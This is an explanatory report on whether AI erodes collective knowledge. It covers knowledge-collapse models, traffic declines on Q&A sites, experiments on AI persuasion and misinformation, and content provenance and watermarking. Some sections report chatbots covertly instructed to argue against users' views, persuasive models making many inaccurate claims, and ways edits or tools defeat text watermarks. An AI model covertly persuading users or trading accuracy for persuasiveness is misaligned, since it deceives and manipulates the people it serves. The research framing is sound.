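For communities at risk of collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy. A regulator first suppresses personalized AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy by adding random noise. A community already above the tipping point can skip the first phase. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, repeats the proposal but adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may also work.

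The calculation leaves out the welfare lost during the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so no finite period affects the result. By that measure, withholding good medical advice for ten years would do no harm. They also assume that AI advice stays with the person who receives it. In practice, people copy answers into web pages and reports, so deliberately adding noise to the answers would put more errors into the epistemic commons.

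Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could enforce a cap on AI accuracy. No company wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define in a regulation, and governments would struggle to verify compliance abroad. They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling of checked human knowledge, which requires no limit on AI.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

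Whether collapse occurs depends on the elasticity of people's learning effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licenses, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well, while people who learn only to finish a task may stop. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. Some fields could therefore be at risk while others are not.

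AI already adds to general knowledge, so the assumption that it adds none is out of date. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose predictions biologists can use. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI discover a fixed amount each period. The worst outcome is then a low level of knowledge instead of none, but more accurate AI advice still reduces that level. This result depends on discovery staying fixed while advice improves. If the same advances improve both, general knowledge could grow even as people make less effort.

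Another objection is that everyone in the model has the same motives and makes decisions for only one period. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap, and that some older people spend their time passing on knowledge instead of solving their own problems. Robbins borrows from an anthropological theory that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped provide for the young. In this account, senior experts would keep adding to general knowledge even if AI removed every novice's reason to learn, so the stock could not fall to zero.

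The equation above supports Robbins on this point. In the example, people had to add 5 units per period to maintain a stock of 5. If dedicated experts add only 0.1 units and everyone else stops, the stock settles at about 0.95, so a fiftieth of the former contributions preserves almost a fifth of the knowledge. But experts retire, and today's novices have to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level work can interrupt this succession. Overlapping generations may therefore only delay a decline.

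People may also notice when AI advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others in which people either learn for themselves or copy from one another and from an AI system. Easy copying did not make the population better off in the long run, because copied knowledge goes out of date. Copying did help the population when people whose copied answers had failed worked the problem out for themselves.

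### Peterson's narrower knowledge

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) had already used "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which people keep learning but from a narrower range of ideas. Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 simulated people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or not learn. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples.

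Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as the other kind, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The gap was smaller when people responded quickly to how valuable recent samples of each kind had been.

Two assumptions produce most of the effect. The first is that AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The second is that each new generation treats current public knowledge as all there is to know and searches only within it. Without that assumption, the tails become thinner but do not keep shrinking.

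Peterson tested how narrow AI answers are by repeatedly asking two small models, now old, to list twenty languages. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a study of real GPT use in which Qiu and others found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. Diversity rose in some periods, so the study only partly supports Peterson.

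### Lost contributions on Stack Overflow

A site can lose visitors without losing contributors, and it can lose contributors without its content getting worse. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has certainly lost contributions. The number of questions it received fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI cannot explain the whole decline because the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

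The best evidence that AI caused part of the decline in Stack Overflow activity comes from a comparison with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. Maria del Rio-Chanona and others (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, a result reported in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025). The estimate does not cover the much larger fall since then.

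AI's effect is hard to isolate, as a smaller site shows. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for programmers working with a cryptocurrency network, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the number of questions had already fallen by 64% during a cryptocurrency slump from 2018 to 2020, and another slump began in 2022. The most established users supplied 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022, so most of the experts had stopped answering before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

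The questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are harder than before. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects with many earlier questions came to make up a smaller share, which would be expected if chatbots answer best where they had the most training text.

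Programmers are almost certainly posting fewer advanced questions as well as fewer easy ones, even if advanced questions make up a larger share of the total. The study covers over two million questions from five years, an average of at least 33,000 a month. If 15% were advanced, that is about 5,000 a month, more than three times the number of questions of any kind in July 2026.

Stack Overflow already has answers to most basic questions, so losing one more explanation of a loop matters little and saves volunteers some work. Losing the first public answer about a new tool matters more. The evidence on new tools is somewhat reassuring, since questions about OpenAI's API grew from 0.008% to 0.15% of the total.

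### No similar decline on Reddit

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities where AI is a poorer substitute. From the six months starting in December 2022, it measured changes against the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the 95% interval rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

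They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found differences between kinds of community as large as the published effects of AI. For example, posts to communities that answer idle questions fell by 18% relative to hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at that rate for at least five years. AI-written posts do not seem to have hidden a large fall in human ones, because the share of posts written by AI grew only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities.

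The result covers an early period, when fewer people used chatbots. In 2024 and 2025, the number of posts to the advice communities was 24% higher relative to hobby groups, but the cause is unclear because Google had by then made a licensing deal with Reddit and begun showing AI Overviews. The drift that Ibrahim and Zaki found on Reddit also doesn't show that Stack Overflow was drifting away from its Russian and Chinese counterparts. One plausible reason for the difference is that programmers can test a chatbot's answer by running the code, while someone with a legal problem may want to hear from people who have had the same problem.

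Kallel and El Louadi add that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning, but in private chats and company documents. If so, their knowledge still exists, but strangers can no longer find it, and the stock of public knowledge still grows more slowly.

### Wikipedia and news sites

Wikipedia has lost some visits, but the evidence that AI caused this is weak. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's traffic fell 6.1% while ChatGPT's grew, but it had no comparison group. Automated visitors have also become more expensive. Noroozian and colleagues cite an April 2025 report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that crawlers collecting pages in bulk accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Downloads of images and other media had raised the foundation's bandwidth use by 50% since January 2024.

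Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, but contributions have not fallen uniformly. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) compared activity on other English Wikipedia pages with activity on articles after ChatGPT's release. Relative to articles, edits fell by 22% on the pages where volunteers set policy and organize their work, and by 25% on the discussion pages attached to them, while the number of new users rose by 43.5% on the pages for discussing articles. Since AI may also have changed how people edit articles, the comparison shows a shift in activity, not an overall decline.

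*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) fits a mathematical model to Wikipedia's growth. The estimated contribution of each active editor to new pages fell from 0.70 before ChatGPT to 0.22 afterward, while the coefficient for AI rose from zero to 0.96. But the data did not show which pages were written by AI, so its contribution is inferred from monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views.

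News publishers depend more directly on visits, which bring in advertising and subscriptions. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of searches that did not. Some of that gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that need only a short answer. The figures also cover all websites, so they do not show how much income newsrooms have lost or whether they publish less. Summaries can also increase activity elsewhere. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that AI Overviews raised comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google lists, with no detectable change in posts.

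### Williams on enclosure

Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that enclosure threatens science more than neglect does. Williams notes that England's common fields disappeared because landowners took them, not because villagers overgrazed them, and that a way of life disappeared with them. AI companies now hope to earn trillions of dollars from models trained on work that scientists, volunteers and writers shared. The largest payment in return so far is a settlement of about $1.5 billion over books.

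Williams also argues that AI burdens the institutions that maintain the scientific commons by making bad contributions easy to produce. ArXiv has restricted review articles in computer science and limited how often people may submit papers. Williams cites an estimate of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025 and warns that the volume of such work discourages reviewers.

This argument is stronger on the burden on reviewers than on enclosure. Williams concedes that, in a limited sense, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. Private profit from shared work may be unfair, but it is not enclosure in the usual sense unless fewer people can use the work.

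AI can indirectly weaken the incentive to produce public knowledge. Noroozian and colleagues describe how website owners increasingly block crawlers to keep AI companies out. The blocks are often too crude to distinguish commercial crawlers from those run by library archives or research projects, so public collections lose access too. Noroozian and colleagues also cite companies that claim exclusive rights to use digitized books for AI training, even though the books are out of copyright.

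### AI as a producer of public knowledge

AI can also make it easier to add to the commons. Noroozian and colleagues expect it to translate reference works into more languages and improve the catalog descriptions that help people find items in large archives. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines WikiVault, a language-model tool already used by editors of the Korean Wikipedia. The site automatically tags each edit made with the tool so other editors can find and check it.

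Kallel and El Louadi give the examples of a doctor who uses AI to turn a difficult case into a published report and a programmer who uses it to turn a quick fix into documentation. In Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, this raises λ, the amount that each unit of effort adds to general knowledge. If AI reduced effort by 25%, each remaining unit would have to add a third more to make up for it. That seems achievable where writing up a result takes longer than finding it.

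AI can also contribute discoveries. Williams acknowledges "a staggering array of cutting-edge mathematical results", and others can build on a published AI proof as they would on a human one. Mathematics is a favorable case, because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians have strong reasons to publish. A company that solves an engineering problem with a chatbot can now write up the solution in minutes, but it has no more reason than before to share it with competitors.

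## Does AI-made falsehood change what people believe and trust?

A false claim changes someone's beliefs only if that person sees and accepts it. AI could therefore multiply falsehoods without much effect on public opinion. It could also do harm without convincing anyone of a falsehood, if people stop believing true reports because they know fakes are easy to make.

### The case that fears are overblown

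In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) concluded that three fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people read. Falsehoods were already plentiful and mostly free, yet the average internet user saw very few. A small group of very active users, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, read most of them and could easily find more. AI does not give anyone more time to read, so most additional falsehoods would go unnoticed.

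More convincing fakes would also change little if few people see them. Propagandists have long been able to make realistic false images with Photoshop, but they often use cruder ones. AI can also improve reliable news, which has a far larger audience. Suppose 2% of the news people read is false. If AI makes them 1% more likely to accept accurate news, it would have to make them 49% more likely to accept false news to cancel the gain, because they read 49 times as much accurate news. Simon and colleagues put the necessary ratio between the two increases at 20 to 100. This assumes that accepting a falsehood does only as much harm as accepting a truth does good, which may be wrong for a claim about a dangerous drug.

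Political advertisers had already tried tailored messages, with small and inconsistent effects. The main obstacle was the cost of reaching people, which cheaper writing does not reduce.

Most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare there, so their conclusion might no longer hold if those professions weakened.

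They also set aside the mistakes AI makes for well-meaning users, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and do serious harm. Invented references have since spread into thousands of published papers. The argument about demand is also weaker here, because someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question wants a true answer but may get a false one.

### Persuasion in experiments

Chatbots can argue with a reader, unlike an article or an advertisement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52%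 more than a 200-word message written by the same model. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Newer models may also persuade better than professional campaigns. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between how persuasive AI and people were. These results cast doubt on the claim that better quality adds little, at least in conversations people have agreed to have.

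The claim about personalization has held up better. Giving the models information about each participant, or training them on it, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the models to offer many facts and pieces of evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

But the most persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

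| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These figures imply about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. The false claims may be a side effect of the models making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

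Building persuasive AI also does not require a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using these predictions raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conversations in which people mostly chose the subject themselves. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks.

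For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If supporting a $1,500 monthly payment counts as a vote for it, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign shifted it by about one, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

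This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Among those who received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the manipulated chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

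Simon and colleagues argued that the difficulty of reaching people limits misinformation. A company with a popular chatbot already reaches many people, but its users still have to raise the relevant subject, and they rarely ask about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterms. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% of conversations included a request for a voting recommendation.

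Evidence from real elections is consistent with small effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. AI-made propaganda has often reached few people, although claims from one Russian operation spread far enough to draw official denials. Because nobody can rerun an election without AI, this evidence is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one, which can still decide a close race.

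The hidden campaign also tested only one policy, and the researchers kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, though users would be more likely to notice. Support for basic income is also an opinion, so the experiment does not measure how readily people believe false claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has no prior view and may be much easier to mislead.

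### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes make it easier to deny real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that measured it with over 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians, all out of office by the time of the study, said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or accused political opponents of a smear.

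When the report was written, both replies raised support for the politician compared with silence, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became more favorable. When the report was a video, the false claims failed to raise support in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after an election.

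It is unclear how much of this dividend depends on AI. False claims of misinformation worked best against text, which people could fabricate long before language models existed. They also raised support only 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they raised support 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology, so a politician caught in a scandal had a reason to lie rather than apologize.

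The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. They reduced belief in the scandal only in the fifth experiment, which used a clearer question. There, the share of participants who believed the report fell from 44% to about 35%. Politicians may therefore gain support partly by appearing defiant, even among people who don't accept the denial.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling genuine evidence fake even when that evidence is video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine recording of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation). On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants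 rated the two politicians 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim, and about 3.0 after the apology.

The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Because an apology confirms the accusation, some of the difference may reflect the harm that confessing did to the politician. Doubt about whether the video was genuine accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

People may also reject real footage without a politician telling them to. During the 2026 Iran war, AI-generated videos were so common that some people mistook a real video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a fake, according to Wikipedia's article *Liar's dividend*, which cites the *New York Times*.

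### A newspaper's quiz about fake pictures

If fakes make people doubt all news, they may stop reading it or rely more on an outlet they already trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, each took one of two short quizzes. Participants got 28% of the answers right on the quiz that asked which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated, and 88% on the quiz that asked where news pictures had been taken.

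The quiz about AI raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered average trust in news sources by 0.05 standard deviations, though an earlier version of the study reported a drop of 0.1. Trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Yet people who took the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Over the next three days, their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

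Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers care about how sources compare. Suppose a trusted newspaper makes one error a week and other sources make three. AI then adds one error to the newspaper and two to the others. The newspaper is now less reliable, but its advantage has grown from two errors to three, so readers have more reason to pay for it. If AI added as many errors to the newspaper as to its rivals, that advantage would not grow, so a newspaper benefits only if it is better than its rivals at keeping fakes out.

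These results may not apply to the wider public. The increase in visits came almost entirely from heavy readers, and people who already distrusted the newspaper might have turned away from news altogether. The concern may also fade. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation.

News organizations could also damage trust through their own use of AI. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers careless use by newsrooms, governments and politicians a greater danger than persuasive chatbots. People in many countries already expect AI to make these institutions worse. Simon warns of the danger from careless use but does not measure how much it has reduced trust.

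### Warnings that reduce belief in true news

Teaching people about fakes can make them doubt accurate reports. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an online experiment, found that lessons about generative AI made news less believable. Grohmann and colleagues cite other research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information less credible.

A general loss of belief in news can do more harm than good because most news is true. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each story. On average, the warning prevents 0.5 false beliefs and 9.5 true ones. To prevent as many false beliefs as true ones, it would have to reduce belief in each false story 19 times as much as in each true one.

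Correcting a specific falsehood avoids much of this harm. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. The article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI system had written it, which is one reason to doubt that labels on AI content will reduce this influence much by themselves. A warning beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's claims afterward reduced its influence, but only the warning and the debunking together eliminated it.

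### Shared verifiability

People who need to act together must know whether a claim is true and also expect others to accept it. A claim has shared verifiability if people can check it and know that others can check it too. A published vote count has this quality if observers from every party watched the counting, while a private tip lacks it even if it is accurate.

Suppose a video shows a minister taking a bribe, and two parties must both vote to remove the minister. Each party gains 10 units if both vote for removal and loses 20 if it does so alone. If a party thinks the other will accept the video with probability *p*, it should vote for removal only if

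10*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

Both parties may be certain the video is genuine, but if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will accept it, neither acts and the minister stays in office. A false claim that the video is a deepfake could therefore succeed without fooling either party, by making each less sure that the other will accept the video. A laboratory that both parties are known to trust could raise that chance, *p*, above two-thirds by authenticating the video, without changing what either party believes about it.

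Surveys that cover only people's own beliefs would miss this harm. Exaggerated fears could also contribute to it. Simon and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see misinformation as a threat partly because they think others are gullible. Most Americans believe AI has spread falsehoods online, even though the main test of web accuracy found no increase. Someone who overestimates how many others have been deceived will be less willing to act on shared facts. But we don't know how often this stops people from cooperating, and the experiments on the liar's dividend did not test it.

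A widely trusted news outlet can provide shared verifiability if its readers know that others trust it too. The German newspaper's gain in subscribers would help with this only if people with different politics turned to the same outlet. If each group relied more on its own outlet, everyone could feel better informed but find it harder to agree.

### AI that corrects false beliefs

The same ability to marshal facts can correct false beliefs. In a trial published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then responded to those reasons in conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average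 of 0.45 standard deviations. They also cite a study in which such conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the effect does not seem to depend on people believing that machines are impartial.

These effects come from conversations that researchers arranged. Few people ask a chatbot to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, just as few asked about basic income, so the effect on the public could be much smaller. A chatbot that brought up corrections uninvited might also annoy its users. The method can be used to promote falsehoods as well as truth, since whoever controls a chatbot can tell it to argue for either side.

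Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also rated, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. That agreement is close enough to compare the accuracy of different chatbots, though the model could still be wrong about any single claim.

Accurate fact-checking does not guarantee that readers become better informed. In a 2024 experiment, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it labeled them "unsure". Newer models should make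 fewer such mistakes, but readers will still need to know how much weight to give an "unsure" verdict.

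## Can marking the origin of content protect reliable information?

People who cannot check whether a claim is true may still be able to check where it came from. Provenance is a record of a piece of content's origin and later changes. A camera or an AI system can attach a signed record to each file it makes, and developers can build a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into a language model's word choices. If a text has neither, a detector can estimate from its style whether AI wrote it. All three methods provide evidence of origin, which helps readers judge accuracy only to the extent that the two are related.

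### Signed records

The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations. A program that follows the standard first lists facts about a file, such as the device or AI system that made it, when it was made, and any edits. It then adds a hash of the content, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel. Finally, it signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the list, and recompute the hash to confirm that the file has not changed since. Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed entries, so the file includes a record of its history.

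A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made certain statements about an exact file, but those statements may be false. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign an unaltered photograph of a staged scene.

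Signed records are easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Plain text can't carry such a record, so a paragraph copied from a signed document loses the record.

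The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) put C2PA's membership at more than 6,000 organizations and affiliates by early 2026, but described adoption as uneven. Many genuine files still have no record of their origin, so a missing record is not evidence that a file is fake.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark stays with the words when someone copies them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several acceptable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather, and uses random numbers to pick among them. A watermarking model instead calculates those numbers from a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text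 matches it more often than it would by chance.

A simplified version shows how the test works. Suppose the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by a coin toss that depends on the four words before it. The model draws two candidates using its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time. If both are the same word, it scores 1 half the time. When the candidates differ at half of all positions, the expected share of ones is

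0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

Text written without the key has about 50% ones. A 200-word passage averages 100 ones without the watermark and 125 with it, and chance typically moves the count by about seven. A test that flags passages with at least 117 ones catches about 89% of watermarked passages and wrongly flags about 1% of others. For 50-word passages, a test with a similar false alarm rate catches only about a quarter of those with the watermark.

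The watermark is weakest in factual text. Names, dates and figures, which readers of a reference work most need to trust, carry almost no mark because the model has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the two candidates differ at only a tenth of positions, the 200-word passage averages 105 ones and the test detects about 5% of watermarked passages.

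Editing weakens detection more than the number of changed words suggests, because each word's score also depends on the words before it. A score survives only if that word and the previous four are all intact. When a random quarter of the words are changed, the probability of this is 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%, and the detection rate in the example falls from 89% to about 7%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar drop for OpenAI's watermark, from about 80% to 17%, for 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%.

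A detected watermark shows that one company's model probably chose some of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates a reporter's article, the translation carries the watermark even though every fact came from the reporter.

Failing to find a watermark proves even less. Another company's model may have written the text and watermarked it with a different key, or someone may have run a downloadable model that adds no watermark. People can also remove watermarks. CREATe, a copyright research center in Glasgow, reports that a developer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

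Images offer more places to hide a watermark, and they can also carry a signed record. OpenAI uses both for its images because a watermark may survive changes that destroy the record, while the record gives more information.

### What a detector's verdict means

Style detectors work without a key or the cooperation of the company that built the model. Some are trained on examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable each word is to a language model. A positive result shows that a text resembles AI writing, but some people naturally write that way. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers and found that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages, but rewriting can still hide AI authorship, and short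 passages offer little evidence.

How much a flag means also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of human ones (its specificity). If 1,000 of 10,000 pages are AI-written, it flags 950 of those and 90 human pages, so about 91% of flagged pages are AI-written. If only 100 are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 99 human pages, and the share falls to about 49%. In general,

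share of flags that are correct = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*]

As in the earlier correction for detector errors, *p* is the share of pages written by AI, *s* is the share of those pages that are caught, and *e* is the false alarm rate. The same formula applies to watermarks if *p* is the share of pages written by the models of the company that adds the watermark.

| Test | Share caught | False alarm rate | Flags correct when *p* is 10% | Flags correct when *p* is 1% |
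|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| Same detector with fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |
| OpenAI watermark, unedited text | 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| OpenAI watermark, a quarter of words changed | 17% | 1% | 65% | 15% |

A flag is therefore more likely to be correct on a new marketing article, where AI text is common, than on a university page. Passing the test can be weak evidence that a person wrote the page. If 10% of pages are AI-written and people have edited those pages as in the last row, 8.5% of the pages that pass are still AI-written.

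Reducing false alarms helps most when AI text is rare, and a watermark makes this easy for long texts. In the earlier example, a 1,000-word passage averages 625 ones with the watermark and 500 without it. A test that requires at least 580 ones would catch over 99% of watermarked passages and wrongly flag fewer than one in a million passages without a watermark. A short or heavily edited passage cannot carry that much information.

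### Origin and accuracy

Even a perfect test of origin would not separate true pages from false ones. Suppose 24% of pages are AI-written, 5% of those are false, and 4% of human-written pages are false. Removing every AI-written page would lower the share of false pages from 4.24% to 4%, but would discard 19 true pages for each false one.

A signature can't separate reliable information from misinformation. A propaganda site could sign every article it publishes, and the signatures would correctly show that the articles came from that site. An honest blogger who had never heard of C2PA, a standard for signing content, would have no signature. If readers took a signature as a sign of truth, they would trust the propaganda site more and the blogger less.

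Marking the origin of content helps most when the origin itself is in dispute. The Russian operators who used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents relied on readers believing the documents came from somewhere else. A signed record could show that an election authority published a set of results, or that a photograph supposedly taken yesterday is six years old. It could also help answer a politician who calls a genuine video fake, provided the camera signed the video and people on both sides trust the signature.

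### How labels affect readers

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal in content, from labeling, which tells people that AI made the content. A label helps readers if it makes them doubt false content more than true content, but experiments suggest that AI labels often lower belief in both.

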